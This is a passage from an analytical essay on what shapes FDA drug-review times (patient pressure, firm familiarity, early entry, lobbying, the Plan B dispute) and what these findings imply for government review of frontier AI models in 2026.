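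FDA reviews were shorter when the disease a drug treated had wealthier advocacy groups and more media coverage. Party control of Congress or the presidency made no measurable difference. In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), Carpenter noted that arthritis drugs won approval faster than asthma drugs, although asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays. Arthritis patients tended to be older, richer and more politically active.

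In a companion working paper, *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) measured how often the Washington Post had mentioned each disease in the years before a drug's submission. An increase of 289 stories was associated with a review 8.7 months shorter, against a predicted average of 24.2 months. That effect is large, but so is the increase, since the average disease in their data had about 100 stories. At the same rate, 30 more stories would shorten a review by less than a month.

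Money had a more limited role. A bigger budget for a disease's richest advocacy group was associated with shorter reviews only when several drugs for the disease were already on the market. The estimates imply that this began at around the sixth drug. Carpenter and colleagues give the example that a group like the American Heart Association does little for the first drug for a rare heart rhythm problem and more for the twentieth drug for high blood pressure. They also tested five measures of party control and of the ideology of the committees overseeing the FDA, and none had a statistically significant effect.

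Only 184 of the 766 drugs in the full sample had complete information on the disease, and those without it were mostly for rare conditions. The researchers counted news stories from before each review ended, so a quick approval could not have caused the coverage. But another factor could have caused both. Promising trial results, for example, might bring a disease more news stories and also strengthen the company's application.

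Staffing also affects review speed. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) reports that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. On that estimate, the agency would need roughly 260 more staff to match the effect of 289 news stories. New staff can speed up every review, whereas an agency that responds to publicity by reassigning existing reviewers delays other products.

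### AIDS activism and the FDA

The campaign for AIDS drugs is the best-known case of patients pressing a regulator. On October 11, 1988, about 1,500 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, to demand faster research and approval. ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* describes the protest as the first national action by ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. Eight days later, the FDA announced new procedures for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. If a drug looked promising in early tests, the agency could let the company skip the final phase, which would cut the usual three to seven years by a third to a half. One history, *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, credits the activists with speeding up approval by two or more years.

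Eight days between the protest and the announcement is very little time to write new procedures, so the timing doesn't prove that the protest worked. At the announcement, FDA commissioner Frank Young said he had been working on the plan for four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*. The plan grew out of a request from a deregulation task force under Vice President George Bush, who was then running for president. Some activists suspected that the administration had timed the announcement to help his campaign, which Young denied.

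In *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, Davis and Abraham (2013) argue that, contrary to the usual account, the drug industry and the Reagan administration were pushing the FDA toward faster reviews before AIDS activism emerged. In 1985 the agency changed its rules so that companies could send summaries of trial data in place of most individual patient records, which FDA managers expected to save six months per review. The change applied to all new drugs, whether or not they improved on older ones.

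The FDA had also moved quickly on AIDS before the protest. It reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in three and a half months, relying on a single trial with 281 patients. When the activists arrived in Rockville the following year, no new AIDS drug application was waiting for a decision, so they had no pending review to shorten.

Davis and Abraham make a good case that activists did not start the general move toward faster reviews. Their evidence bears less on Carpenter's findings, because he compared drugs that the FDA reviewed in the same period. Industry pressure could have shortened reviews in general while patient groups influenced which drugs went first. Carpenter also points to ddI, a later AIDS drug. Protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters during its review, and the agency approved it quickly, although nobody can know how long the review would have taken without the protests.

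The AIDS case fits poorly with Carpenter's assumption that patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for new ones. Carpenter and colleagues write that political pressure fell considerably after AZT's approval in 1987, but the Rockville protest came a year later. By then many patients had developed resistance to AZT, so they still needed other drugs.

The drug industry also benefited from the campaign. Its trade association persuaded the government to extend the faster procedures to severely debilitating diseases such as osteoporosis and rheumatoid arthritis, which offered much larger markets. The FDA had wanted to require further studies after these quick approvals, but the industry objected and the final rules left the studies voluntary.

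### When pressure reflects a real need

A shorter review for a prominent disease is not necessarily a distortion, because patients who protest may be giving the regulator accurate information about how much they lose by waiting.

In the invented example, suppose a dangerous release does the public 100 units of harm and each week of delay does 1. Stopping after four clean weeks then produces an average total harm of 7.0 per product, and stopping after one week produces 8.5. If a week of delay really does 2 units of harm, the four-week policy produces 10.9 and the one-week policy 9.5. A regulator who ignores a real need for earlier release therefore adds 1.4 units of harm per product, about as much as the 1.5 added by one who gives in to pressure when there is no such need.

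Some evidence suggests that the FDA does respond to need. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster if they treated diseases that kept people in the hospital longer. He also told the Harvard Gazette that if market size set the pace, the FDA should have approved Viagra 20 to 50 times faster than Gleevec, a breakthrough drug for a rare leukemia, but it did not.

Other findings are harder to explain by need. In the 2004 working paper, more news coverage was associated with shorter reviews even after the researchers adjusted for how common and how deadly the disease was. Deadliness itself made no clear difference, but the estimates of it came from the mid-1990s and would be a poor guide to how urgent a disease had seemed ten years earlier. The result about rich advocacy groups is more suspicious, because if their influence is greatest when patients already have many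 drugs to choose from, it probably isn't drawing attention to people without treatment. The later drugs might still help patients who can't tolerate the earlier ones.

Even patients who urgently need treatment may know little about a particular drug's safety. Carpenter warns that people who testify for a drug may have experienced a placebo effect, and that a regulator who takes their accounts at face value will overrate the drug and underrate its dangers. Davis and Abraham describe a study of five anti-inflammatory painkillers that the FDA approved in the 1970s and 1980s. None was significantly better than similar drugs already on sale, and safety problems later forced three off the market. AIDS and breast cancer advocates won early access to treatments, but early access did not always produce the best outcomes for patients, according to *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving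 a compromise policy*.

A careful regulator would use what patients say to revise its estimate of the harm caused by a week's delay, but it would need trial data to revise its estimate of how dangerous the treatment is.

Supporters of faster approval also argue that regulators are too cautious to begin with. According to the Cato Institute's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, newspapers covered disasters such as thalidomide far more than the deaths that slow approval caused, because the victims of delay were largely anonymous. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* argues that officials get no credit for lives they save by moving quickly. On this view, patient protests correct an existing bias.

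The evidence for that bias is disputed. Davis and Abraham cite a comparison of 34 important drugs in eight countries, in which the FDA was the third fastest to approve them. They also cite a 1980 congressional study of 27 applications that had been waiting more than three years. These were delayed because the companies had submitted them incomplete, as the companies confirmed.

The opposite complaint is that the people a drug harms have no voice. In ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market*, a former FDA staff member said that the people who died in the trial never show up at the agency's advisory hearings.

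Both complaints can be true at different times. Before a drug is approved, the patients who want it know who they are, but most of the people it will injure have not taken it yet. After approval, the injured can find each other and hire a lawyer. So while the regulator is deciding, it hears mostly from people who want a faster decision, and it faces blame for a mistake only afterward.

### How a scandal lengthens reviews

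After a drug disaster, the public is angrier about the next bad approval than about the next slow one. In the invented example, suppose a scandal doubles the penalty for releasing a dangerous product from 100 to 200, while the penalty for each week of waiting stays at 1. The regulator now tests for six weeks instead of four and stops when the risk is down to 1.9 percent. If the penalty for waiting also doubles, the review goes back to four weeks, because only the ratio of the two penalties matters. A regulator under heavy pressure from both sides may therefore take as long as one under little pressure.

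Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Companies then began to complain that a frightened FDA was sending more "approvable" letters, which told a company that its drug could win approval if it met further conditions, often by supplying more data. Chris Milne of the industry-funded Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development counted 35 such letters from 2001 to 2004, Pharmaceutical Executive reported. They had delayed approval by 20 months on average. The FDA then sent 36 in less than two years from January 2006, more than double the earlier rate.

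The increase is consistent with scandal making regulators slower, but weaker applications could also have caused it. The magazine itself asked whether the FDA had raised its safety standards or was delaying decisions until the political controversy passed, two possibilities that would be hard to tell apart from outside the agency.

The extra caution slows some firms more than others. *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, found that companies with high scientific standing got faster approval, and that their advantage grew after a major product withdrawal elsewhere in the industry. A withdrawal by one company can therefore delay a little-known competitor more than a highly regarded one.

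### Who presses AI reviewers

Customers and investors want AI reviews to be fast. Customers who have built their work around a model lose money when it is unavailable, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over the Fable 5 shutdown. Investors lose money when a release is delayed. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that in drug review, investors, financial analysts and patient groups make themselves heard near the deadline. AI investors have at least as much reason to press reviewers for a decision.

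Rivalry with China puts AI reviewers under a kind of pressure that drug reviewers seldom face. President Trump cited China when he postponed the executive order in May. This pressure applies to every American developer, so by itself it should shorten all reviews without favoring any firm. It could still favor one firm if officials came to believe that the country's lead depended on that firm's model.

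In the 2026 episodes, the visible pressure for delay came from officials and Amazon. The advocacy groups that wrote to the White House in August asked it to publish its review framework, not to lengthen reviews. Security officials may have been acting for people a model could harm.

People whom an AI model might harm are much harder to organize than patients, who share a diagnosis and often have doctors and charities to bring them together. Even rare diseases produce determined campaigns. The Mighty reported that advocates recently staged a symbolic funeral outside the FDA's headquarters. Others took a dispute over an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease to the White House, according to *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

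By contrast, someone whose hospital will suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack next year cannot know it today. The risk is spread over millions of people and is small for each of them, so hardly anyone has a reason to spend time or money on a campaign. Even after an attack, the victims may never find out which model the attackers used.

This also makes pressure for early access less informative to reviewers of AI models than to reviewers of drugs. A patient who asks for early access to a drug will bear its risks, so the request shows that the patient thinks those risks are worth taking. A company that asks for early access to an AI model may get most of the benefit while other people bear much of the risk, so its request shows how much it wants the model but very little about whether the public should accept that risk.

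Reviewers should give more weight to a bank or power company that wants a model quickly to find and fix flaws in its own software than to others asking for a faster review. Its request is made on safety grounds, since delay could leave it exposed to attackers who already have similar tools. The company should first have to show that it plans to use the model this way.

A serious incident would probably reverse the pressure quickly, because there would be identifiable victims and officials would have to explain why they approved the model. AI review times could therefore vary more than drug review times, with short reviews while the harm is hypothetical and long ones after it happens. A developer whose model came up for review just after a competitor's disaster would face a longer review, even if its own model were safer.

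Public pressure can also favor large developers even when no official intends it. A company with millions of customers has many people who will complain about a delay, while a start-up with a better model may have almost none. Pressure on the FDA is at least about a disease, so any firm with a drug for that disease can benefit. An AI company's customers mostly want that company's next model, so their complaints mostly help that company.

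## Why large and familiar firms are reviewed faster

Public pressure speeds up the review of drugs for particular diseases, but some companies get quicker decisions across many diseases. In the sample from Carpenter and colleagues' 2004 working paper, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of applications from the largest companies within 15 months, compared with 15 percent of those from small companies. The FDA never approved about one in four of the small companies' drugs.

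Political clout, which many people suspect, is only one possible explanation for faster reviews of big firms. The regulator may know these firms better, or the firms may write better applications, have more scientific prestige, or be first to develop treatments for new diseases. The cause matters because officials who do favors need supervision, while those who have never dealt with a firm need information about it.

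### How an unbiased reviewer can favor a known firm

In the invented stopping example, unfamiliarity alone can lengthen a review. If each week of waiting counts as a loss of 1, the reviewer stops testing once the probability of danger falls below 4 percent.

Now suppose the reviewer judges a known firm's product 10 percent likely to be dangerous but a newcomer's 20 percent likely, because nobody at the agency has worked with the newcomer.

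| Clean weeks so far | Probability of danger, known firm | Probability of danger, newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 3.4% (release) | 7.3% |
| 5 | | 5.6% |
| 6 | | 4.3% |
| 7 | | 3.2% (release) |

The new firm waits seven weeks for review and the familiar firm waits four, though no one intends to favor the familiar firm. The reviewer holds both firms to the same standard and releases both products at nearly the same level of risk.

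The extra three weeks are justified if newcomers' products really are dangerous twice as often, but not if this newcomer is as safe as the known firm. Its true starting risk is then 10 percent, and the fifth, sixth and seventh weeks bring benefits of 0.85, 0.64 and 0.48, each less than the loss of 1 that a week of review causes. The reviewer cannot tell which case applies, and the newcomer can do little to prove its safety except submit more products.

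Carpenter shows that a newcomer can wait longer even when the reviewer thinks its product is no more dangerous than a known firm's. Suppose releasing a product brings 15 units of benefit and the reviewer expects it to do 10 units of harm, whichever firm made it. For the known firm, the reviewer is confident that the harm lies between 8 and 12, so no plausible test result would change the decision to release. For the newcomer, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 20, so the reviewer keeps testing in case it exceeds 15.

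In Carpenter's model, a product's danger has one part that belongs to the product and another that reflects how careful the firm is. The reviewer's uncertainty about the firm, measured as a variance, starts at 1. If the regulator has approved all of the firm's *M* earlier products, it falls to

1 / (1 + M)

The first approved product cuts the uncertainty in half, and the second cuts it to a third of its original level. Going from nine products to ten barely changes it. If this is right, most of a newcomer's disadvantage disappears after a few submissions, provided the firm survives long enough to make them.

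Familiarity can even outweigh a bad record. Carpenter compares two identical products with identical test results, one from an unknown firm and one from a known firm whose products are somewhat more dangerous than average. The known firm's product can still be approved faster if the firm's record is not too bad and the approval comes fairly early.

Established firms gain an advantage over new ones even though the regulator wants only to guard its reputation for safety and respond to patients. Carpenter calls this protection without capture. Insulating the agency from politics would not remove the advantage, because politics did not create it. Staff turnover might make it worse. Carpenter conjectures that famous firms lose less than obscure ones when experienced reviewers leave, because the new reviewers have already heard of the famous firms.

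A firm could benefit from political influence as well as familiarity. In Carpenter's model, influence also increases the advantage of being first to treat a disease.

### What the drug data show

If familiarity explains why large firms do well, the advantage of size should shrink once researchers account for how many drugs each firm has already submitted. Carpenter and colleagues tested this on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000, including many that the FDA had not approved.

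Earlier studies had mostly left out unapproved drugs, and so missed many of the applications on which small firms did worst. Adding them roughly doubled the coefficient on firm size. With them included, a company with $5.8 billion in sales could expect a decision about two months sooner than one with $2.1 billion.

The researchers then added each firm's number of past submissions, and the effect of firm size fell by about 30 percent. When they also accounted for mergers, it fell by as much as 55 percent. Disease politics, meaning patient groups, news coverage and the order in which drugs reached each disease, explained another 15 to 20 percent. Together these factors explained up to 70 percent of the large-firm advantage.

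The familiarity effect was large. Going from one submission to 30, the range between the least and most experienced firms in the data, was associated with a review 15 to 18 months shorter. Review times fell fairly steadily as submissions increased, whereas Carpenter's formula implies that the first few submissions should matter most. The number of submissions may therefore also measure something else, such as a firm's skill at preparing applications.

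The main weakness in the evidence is that a firm with 20 past submissions is not only familiar to the FDA but has also had 20 chances to learn what reviewers want. Carpenter and colleagues think the regulator's learning matters more. When two large companies merge, they keep their regulatory staff and have little to learn about the FDA, but the FDA has a new company to learn about. In the data, each submission by a merged firm did more to shorten its reviews, as one would expect if reviewers were learning. The researchers admit that this is not conclusive and suggest that a better test would be whether the effect changes when FDA staff turn over.

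The data on firms are also incomplete. Only 538 of the 766 drugs had information on the firm, and only 459 had sales figures. Of the 538, 19 percent were unapproved, compared with 41 percent of the full sample, so most of the drugs without firm information were unapproved. The study also starts when a company submits its application. Large firms may gain much of their advantage earlier, during clinical trials, when a small firm might give up before applying.

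The researchers found no consistent evidence that political clout explained faster reviews. Foreign companies, which cannot legally contribute to US campaigns, got decisions about two months sooner than American ones. Older companies, which have had more time to build connections, waited longer than young ones. Large companies were no more likely than small ones to receive priority status, although companies with more past submissions were. Measures of lobbying gave inconsistent results.

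The result for foreign companies is weaker evidence against the clout theory than it looks, because foreign drugs may be better on average, as the economist Mary Olson has suggested. Companies may bring only their strongest candidates to the United States. The results for priority status are more informative, because an official who wanted to help a large firm could have used that status to cut four months from its review.

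### Better applications and scientific prestige

A reviewer who is unsure about a drug may treat the company's characteristics as clues to the drug's quality. In *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, Olson (1997) found that companies got quicker reviews if they were less diversified and spent more of their resources on research. Olson argues that reviewers use such traits to judge the firm's reputation or the quality of its application, and so worry less about approving a dangerous or ineffective drug.

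Olson and Carpenter both describe an honest regulator, but their theories make different predictions about equally good products. In Olson's theory, firm characteristics matter only as clues to quality, so two equally good products should get equally fast reviews once the reviewer can see their quality. In Carpenter's model, the familiar firm would still get a faster review. Testing this would require data on the products' actual quality, which are hard to get.

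*Arbiter of science*, a 2012 study of companies' scientific standing, reports that a firm's status in fields unrelated to a drug sped up the drug's review more than the firm's status in the drug's own field. A company famous for cancer research that submits a heart drug might therefore gain more from that fame than from its reputation in heart medicine. This finding complicates the idea that reviewers are just looking for quality.

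The blog post *FDA Serves Status* quotes an estimate of the effect's size from what appears to be an earlier version of the study. That version measures status by a company's share of all patent citations to drug companies. Drugs from firms in the top 15 percent spent about 200 fewer days in review than drugs from a firm of median status. The earlier version covers 884 applications, while the published abstract gives 839 approved ones, so the published estimate may differ.

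The earlier version found little correlation between a firm's status and its priority ratings, and treated this as a sign that prestigious firms were not submitting better drugs. But a priority rating measures whether a drug might improve on existing treatments, not how complete or well organized the application is, and prestigious firms could easily submit better applications.

The advantage may also have faded. *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* (Olson 2000), which covers drugs the FDA approved between 1990 and 1995, reports that reviewers responded less to differences among firms after Congress introduced user fees in 1992. Olson had already found in a 1999 study that the advantage of established firms had recently disappeared.

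Carpenter and colleagues partly disagree, finding that the advantage of size barely changed after 1992 while the effect of past submissions fell by half. Olson studied only approved drugs, which could have hidden some of the advantage. Still, both sets of results suggest that reviewers came to rely less on what they knew about the firm. User fees brought review deadlines and money for more staff at about the same time, so it is hard to say which caused the change.

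### Being first to treat a disease

Large firms would also look favored if they tended to produce the first drug for a disease and the FDA reviewed first drugs faster. Carpenter calls this early-entrant protection. This explanation assumes that patients who have a treatment that works for them stop pressing the FDA for another.

Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and each new drug works for half of those who still lack a treatment. The first drug helps 500 people, the second 250 and the third 125. The political reward for approving each drug shrinks in the same proportion, so the regulator has less reason to hurry with later drugs. The biggest drop comes between the first and second.

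The regulator can gain less from approving a second drug than from approving the first, even when the second is better. If the second drug works for 60 percent of patients, it helps 300 of the 500 who are still untreated, and it would have to help all 500 for the regulator to earn the same reward. Patients who could switch to it would benefit too, but the model assumes that they no longer campaign.

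In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), Carpenter and six co-authors tested the theory on 1,080 drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. They found that later drugs for a disease took longer to be approved throughout the period. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in line added 3.6 months. The pattern depended much more on characteristics of the disease than of the firm, which they take as evidence for patient pressure and against capture.

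A less political explanation is that reviewers may have more to check when they can compare a new drug with an established standard. The University of Texas at Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020) describes a study by the management scholar Francisco Polidoro Jr. of 291 drugs that the FDA approved over 35 years. More than half of the new drugs took over 20 months when the agency had more information about existing drugs for the condition, compared with 20 percent when it had less. This explanation also depends on the disease and not the firm, so the 2010 result does not rule it out.

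The order is reversed for medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than later ones. The novelty of the technology made little difference. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, attributes the delay to regulatory uncertainty. Financially constrained firms were 25 to 52 percent less common among the first entrants than among later ones.

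Being first speeds up review when patients are pressing for a treatment and the regulator already knows how to judge one, but slows it when the regulator is still working out what to ask for. Large firms may benefit in both cases, because they can afford to be first and can survive a delay.

### Familiarity in AI review

Familiarity could give firms a strong advantage in AI review. Only a few companies build frontier models, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with government testers before the June executive order. The testers have had time to learn how these companies measure risk and whom to call with a question. A start-up with its first frontier model has no such history with the officials who must decide how far to trust its safety tests.

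The August 2026 briefing on the government's unpublished framework probably widened this gap. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies attended. Smaller and open-source laboratories worry that the framework will entrench closed models that customers see as "government-approved." *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) also describes smaller and open-source developers as largely excluded from the preview.

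Companies left out of the briefings have a reasonable complaint, even if officials meant no harm. Briefing the companies most likely to submit a model soon makes sense. But those companies then know what to prepare, so their next submissions will be easier to review, while other companies have to learn the same things by making mistakes.

However, the companies at the briefing may not have learned much. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some people in the industry thought officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk," two of the reported tests for whether the framework covers a model.

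Nolan also reports that a mix of administration officials, rather than one agency, will run the reviews. A newcomer may therefore have to earn the trust of several offices, while its larger competitors already have contacts in most of them.

The episodes of June 2026 are a reason not to push this argument too far. Officials probably knew Anthropic and OpenAI better than any other developers, yet they restricted both. Anthropic's launch was reportedly the first test case for the new order, which put it in a position more like that of a pioneer medical device than a pioneer drug. There is no public record of a small developer's model going through the same process, so nobody can yet compare the waits.

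Small firms may face wrongful rejections as well as slow reviews. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a firm that tests its own product before deciding whether to submit it. When this testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and to reject good products from small ones, but the pattern reverses when testing is long. AI developers are racing one another and have reason to keep their testing short, so the short-testing case seems closer to theirs.

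#### The open-weight exemption

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. This exemption helps some smaller developers. A company trying to catch up with the leaders could release its model openly and avoid the review, while a competitor's closed model might spend up to 30 days in government testing.

The advantage is uncertain. Mitchell reports that administration officials told the industry they were considering whether to bring open models into the framework. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could voluntarily submit a model. If customers start to treat government review as a seal of approval, an exempt developer could lose sales because its models haven't been reviewed.

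The exemption does not depend on company size either. It helps Nvidia, a huge company that develops open-weight models, but not a start-up that keeps its model closed. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that Nolan describes as Washington's greatest worry. Making the review easier to get through would be a less risky way to help small developers.

### Helping newcomers without lowering the standard

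The most direct remedy is to advise first-time applicants before they submit. The best evidence for this comes from the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation, which Congress created in 2012. A company whose drug shows strong early results against a serious disease gets intensive advice from senior FDA staff on how to design its remaining trials. The designation does not change the legal standard for approval.

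*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) compared 60 drugs that received the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation with similar drugs from before it existed, and used other drugs to remove general trends. The designation cut the time from the start of late-stage trials to submission by 23 percent, or about a year. Stern (2024) used comparison drugs that FDA experts had chosen and estimated that the designation cut the time from a meeting after mid-stage trials to approval by 30 percent.

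Chandra and colleagues split the companies by how many drugs they had brought to market. The final stage of trials shortened more for the less experienced half, which fits the idea that these companies had more to learn from the FDA. But when the researchers measured from the mid-stage trials, both halves gained about equally. The claim that the designation helped newcomers most therefore depends on where the measurement starts.

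The designation also did not shorten the FDA's own review. It helped companies reach the regulator sooner, so its effect is only indirect evidence that advice would narrow a gap in review times. The trials also became less rigorous in some respects. They were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random and 45 points less likely to be double-blind (neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug). The researchers found no clear increase in reports of side effects, but they looked only at the first two to six months after approval.

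For AI, the equivalent would be to let a first-time developer discuss its planned safety tests with officials months before release. The current process seems to discourage this, since Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A newcomer could also put an older or smaller model through a practice review. If Carpenter's formula is roughly right, that one review would remove much of the reviewers' uncertainty about the firm.

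Advising firms takes staff time. The FDA received no extra money for the breakthrough program and had to take senior staff away from other work. Choosing whom to advise gives officials another way to favor a firm, and a reviewer who has helped design a company's tests may find it awkward to reject the results. Offering the same help to every first-time applicant would deal with the favoritism, and having different staff conduct the review would make rejection less awkward.

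A common submission format would be cheaper. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern's device study separates uncertainty about how a technology works from uncertainty about what an application should contain. A standard format addresses only the second kind. A start-up would know which test results to send and in what form, and reviewers could compare its answers with those of a company they have reviewed many times. Reviewers would still have to decide whether to believe the start-up's results, so they may need to rerun more of its tests than they would for a familiar company.

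Regulators could also reduce what they require from firms. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the FDA loosened its rules for established types of medical devices. The quantity and quality of new technology rose, most of all among smaller and less experienced firms. But the FDA already understood these types of devices well. Lighter rules might suit a minor update to a reviewed AI model, but using them to help a newcomer with its first frontier model would be risky, because reviewers know least about that product.

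## What political ties and lobbying do to review times

Carpenter and colleagues found no consistent sign that political connections sped up FDA reviews from 1979 to 2000, though people often suspect them when a big firm gets a quick decision. Since 2025, reporters have described drug companies taking their complaints to the White House and FDA decisions changing afterward. Both accounts can be right, because the researchers studied a period when the agency's political superiors mostly stayed out of individual applications, although they were free to step in and sometimes did.

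### What the older studies could detect

Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched for studies that tested whether anything besides trial results affects FDA approvals. They narrowed more than 10,000 records to 15 studies, eight of them from Carpenter's and Olson's research programs. Findings on firms' characteristics were mixed. They found limited evidence that outside pressure shortens reviews, and Carpenter's 2002 study had traced that pressure more to the media and patient groups than to elected officials. They ran their search in February 2025, four months before the FDA announced its national priority vouchers.

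The researchers who did the review suspect that the thin evidence reflects the difficulty of measuring informal influence "rather than the absence of influence" (quoted in Craven 2026, *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*). That is plausible, but all of the review's results are also consistent with the FDA having been well insulated in those years.

An invented example shows how statistics can miss real interference. Researchers have 500 reviews, and 100 of them belong to firms with strong political ties. Officials step in for five of those 100 and cut eight months from each. The average review for a connected firm then falls by 5 × 8 / 100, or 0.4 months. If review times typically vary by 12 months around their average, chance alone will move the gap between the two groups by about

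12 × √(1/100 + 1/400) = 1.3 months

The favors are far too small to stand out from the noise, so the researchers would correctly report no significant effect even though five firms had gained eight months each. A null result like this is good evidence that connected firms don't get a large, routine advantage, but only weak evidence against occasional favors.

Carpenter and colleagues studied only drugs with new active ingredients, not later applications to change how a company could sell an approved drug. The Plan B dispute, the best-documented case of political delay at the FDA, began with one of those later applications, so the study would have excluded it even if it had happened earlier.

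### Lobbying for speed or for scope

Most of the studies that Forrest and colleagues found used review speed as a main outcome. But a company may care more about which uses the FDA approves than about how quickly it approves them. A drug approved for every patient with a disease will usually earn more than one approved only for patients for whom another treatment has failed.

Barber and Diestre (2019), in *Pushing for speed or scope?*, examined 540 new drug applications from 1998 to 2015. They found that lobbying for a broader approval was associated with a longer review, and lobbying for a faster review was associated with a narrower approval.

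Companies with strong intellectual property protection for a drug were more likely to lobby for scope, and those with weak protection were more likely to lobby for speed. Barber and Diestre attribute this to competition. A company whose rivals cannot copy its drug for years has time to wait for a better approval, while a company with rivals close behind needs to get to market quickly.

This may help explain why earlier measures of lobbying gave inconsistent results. If half of the lobbying companies get their reviews two months sooner and the other half accept a two-month delay in exchange for a broader approval, the average effect of lobbying on review time is zero, even though every company got what it wanted.

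The trade-off would exist even without political influence. A broader approval needs more evidence, which takes reviewers longer to check, so a company that asked for less would probably get a faster answer. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies want from lobbying than of officials doing them favors.

*Regulatory Balancing Acts*, which covers FDA medical device approvals from 2002 to 2021, reports that companies that lobbied got faster approval on average, and that the effect was stronger for companies with a record of important inventions. After a product recall, however, the effect could reverse. The paper proposes that regular contact makes reviewers more confident that a company has found the foreseeable risks, until a recall makes that confidence look misplaced. This is closer to the familiarity advantage than to political power. The explanation doesn't easily account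 for why the reversal was strongest after the least serious class of recall. The most serious recalls were rare, so their effect is hard to judge.

### Plan B

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that the FDA approved for prescription use in 1999. It works best within 24 hours of sex, so having to see a doctor first can defeat its purpose. In April 2003 its manufacturer asked to sell it without a prescription to women of all ages, and the FDA set a goal of deciding by February 2004. The agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor.

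Before the FDA refused the application in May 2004, senior staff had heard what the decision would be. Sandra Kweder, a deputy director in the drug center, later testified that a superior had told her the White House was involved. Another official testified that she had been told refusal was the way to appease the administration's supporters.

The manufacturer tried again with a proposal limited to women 16 and older. In January 2005 Steven Galson, the acting head of the drug center, was ready to approve sales to women 17 and older. Lester Crawford, the acting FDA commissioner, took the decision away from him. Galson knew of no other case in which a commissioner had done that. For the next seven months, nobody at the FDA appears to have worked on the application.

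Two senators blocked Crawford's confirmation as commissioner over the delay. To lift the block, the health secretary promised a decision by September 1, 2005. The Senate confirmed Crawford in July. In August he postponed the decision again to ask the public whether the FDA needed a new rule before it could act. The agency received about 47,000 comments and concluded eleven months later that it did not need one. On July 31, 2006, the day before the confirmation hearing for Crawford's successor, the FDA announced that it could approve sales to women 18 and older within weeks.

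In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), federal judge Edward Korman ruled that the FDA had "repeatedly and unreasonably delayed issuing a decision on Plan B for suspect reasons." He found that officials had twice acted only to get the Senate to confirm a commissioner. Nobody admitted to this, and for the 2006 approval he relied heavily on the timing to infer the motive.

Korman ordered the FDA to include 17-year-olds and to reconsider the rest, and the reconsideration took almost three years. In December 2011 the agency was ready to approve a one-pill version for all ages. Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled it, saying that the company's studies lacked data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant. The FDA had told the company it didn't have to supply those data. In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Korman called Sebelius's motive "obviously political," compared the agency's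 delays to a filibuster, and gave the FDA 30 days to remove the restrictions. When the government appealed, he wrote that "the FDA is not the problem" and blamed the secretary, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

The evidence is unusually strong because investigators could compare Plan B with similar applications. Between 1994 and 2004, advisory committees considered 23 requests to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale. Plan B was the only one the FDA rejected after its advisers recommended approval. Congressional investigators also found that the officials who would normally sign the decision had refused to, and that the FDA's reasoning about teenagers' maturity was new.

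In the officials' defense, Galson told the investigators that he had been "90 percent sure" in January 2004 but made his final decision only shortly before the May letter. Many people sincerely worried about young girls using the drug, and a politician may reasonably share that worry. Korman answered that the law allowed the FDA to consider only whether people could use the drug safely and effectively without a doctor.

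The politics of the Plan B case concerned the product and how voters felt about it, and nobody was trying to help a competitor. The case shows that politicians can stop a review, but it is only indirect evidence that they would do so for a friendly company.

The FDA had little protection from political intervention. By law, the health secretary holds the power to approve drugs and delegates it to the commissioner, who delegates it to the drug center. Under President Bush, the commissioner took a decision back from the center, and under President Obama, the secretary took one back from the commissioner. Secretaries and commissioners left most drugs to the center, which is why researchers who averaged over hundreds of drugs found so little political influence.

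### The national priority vouchers

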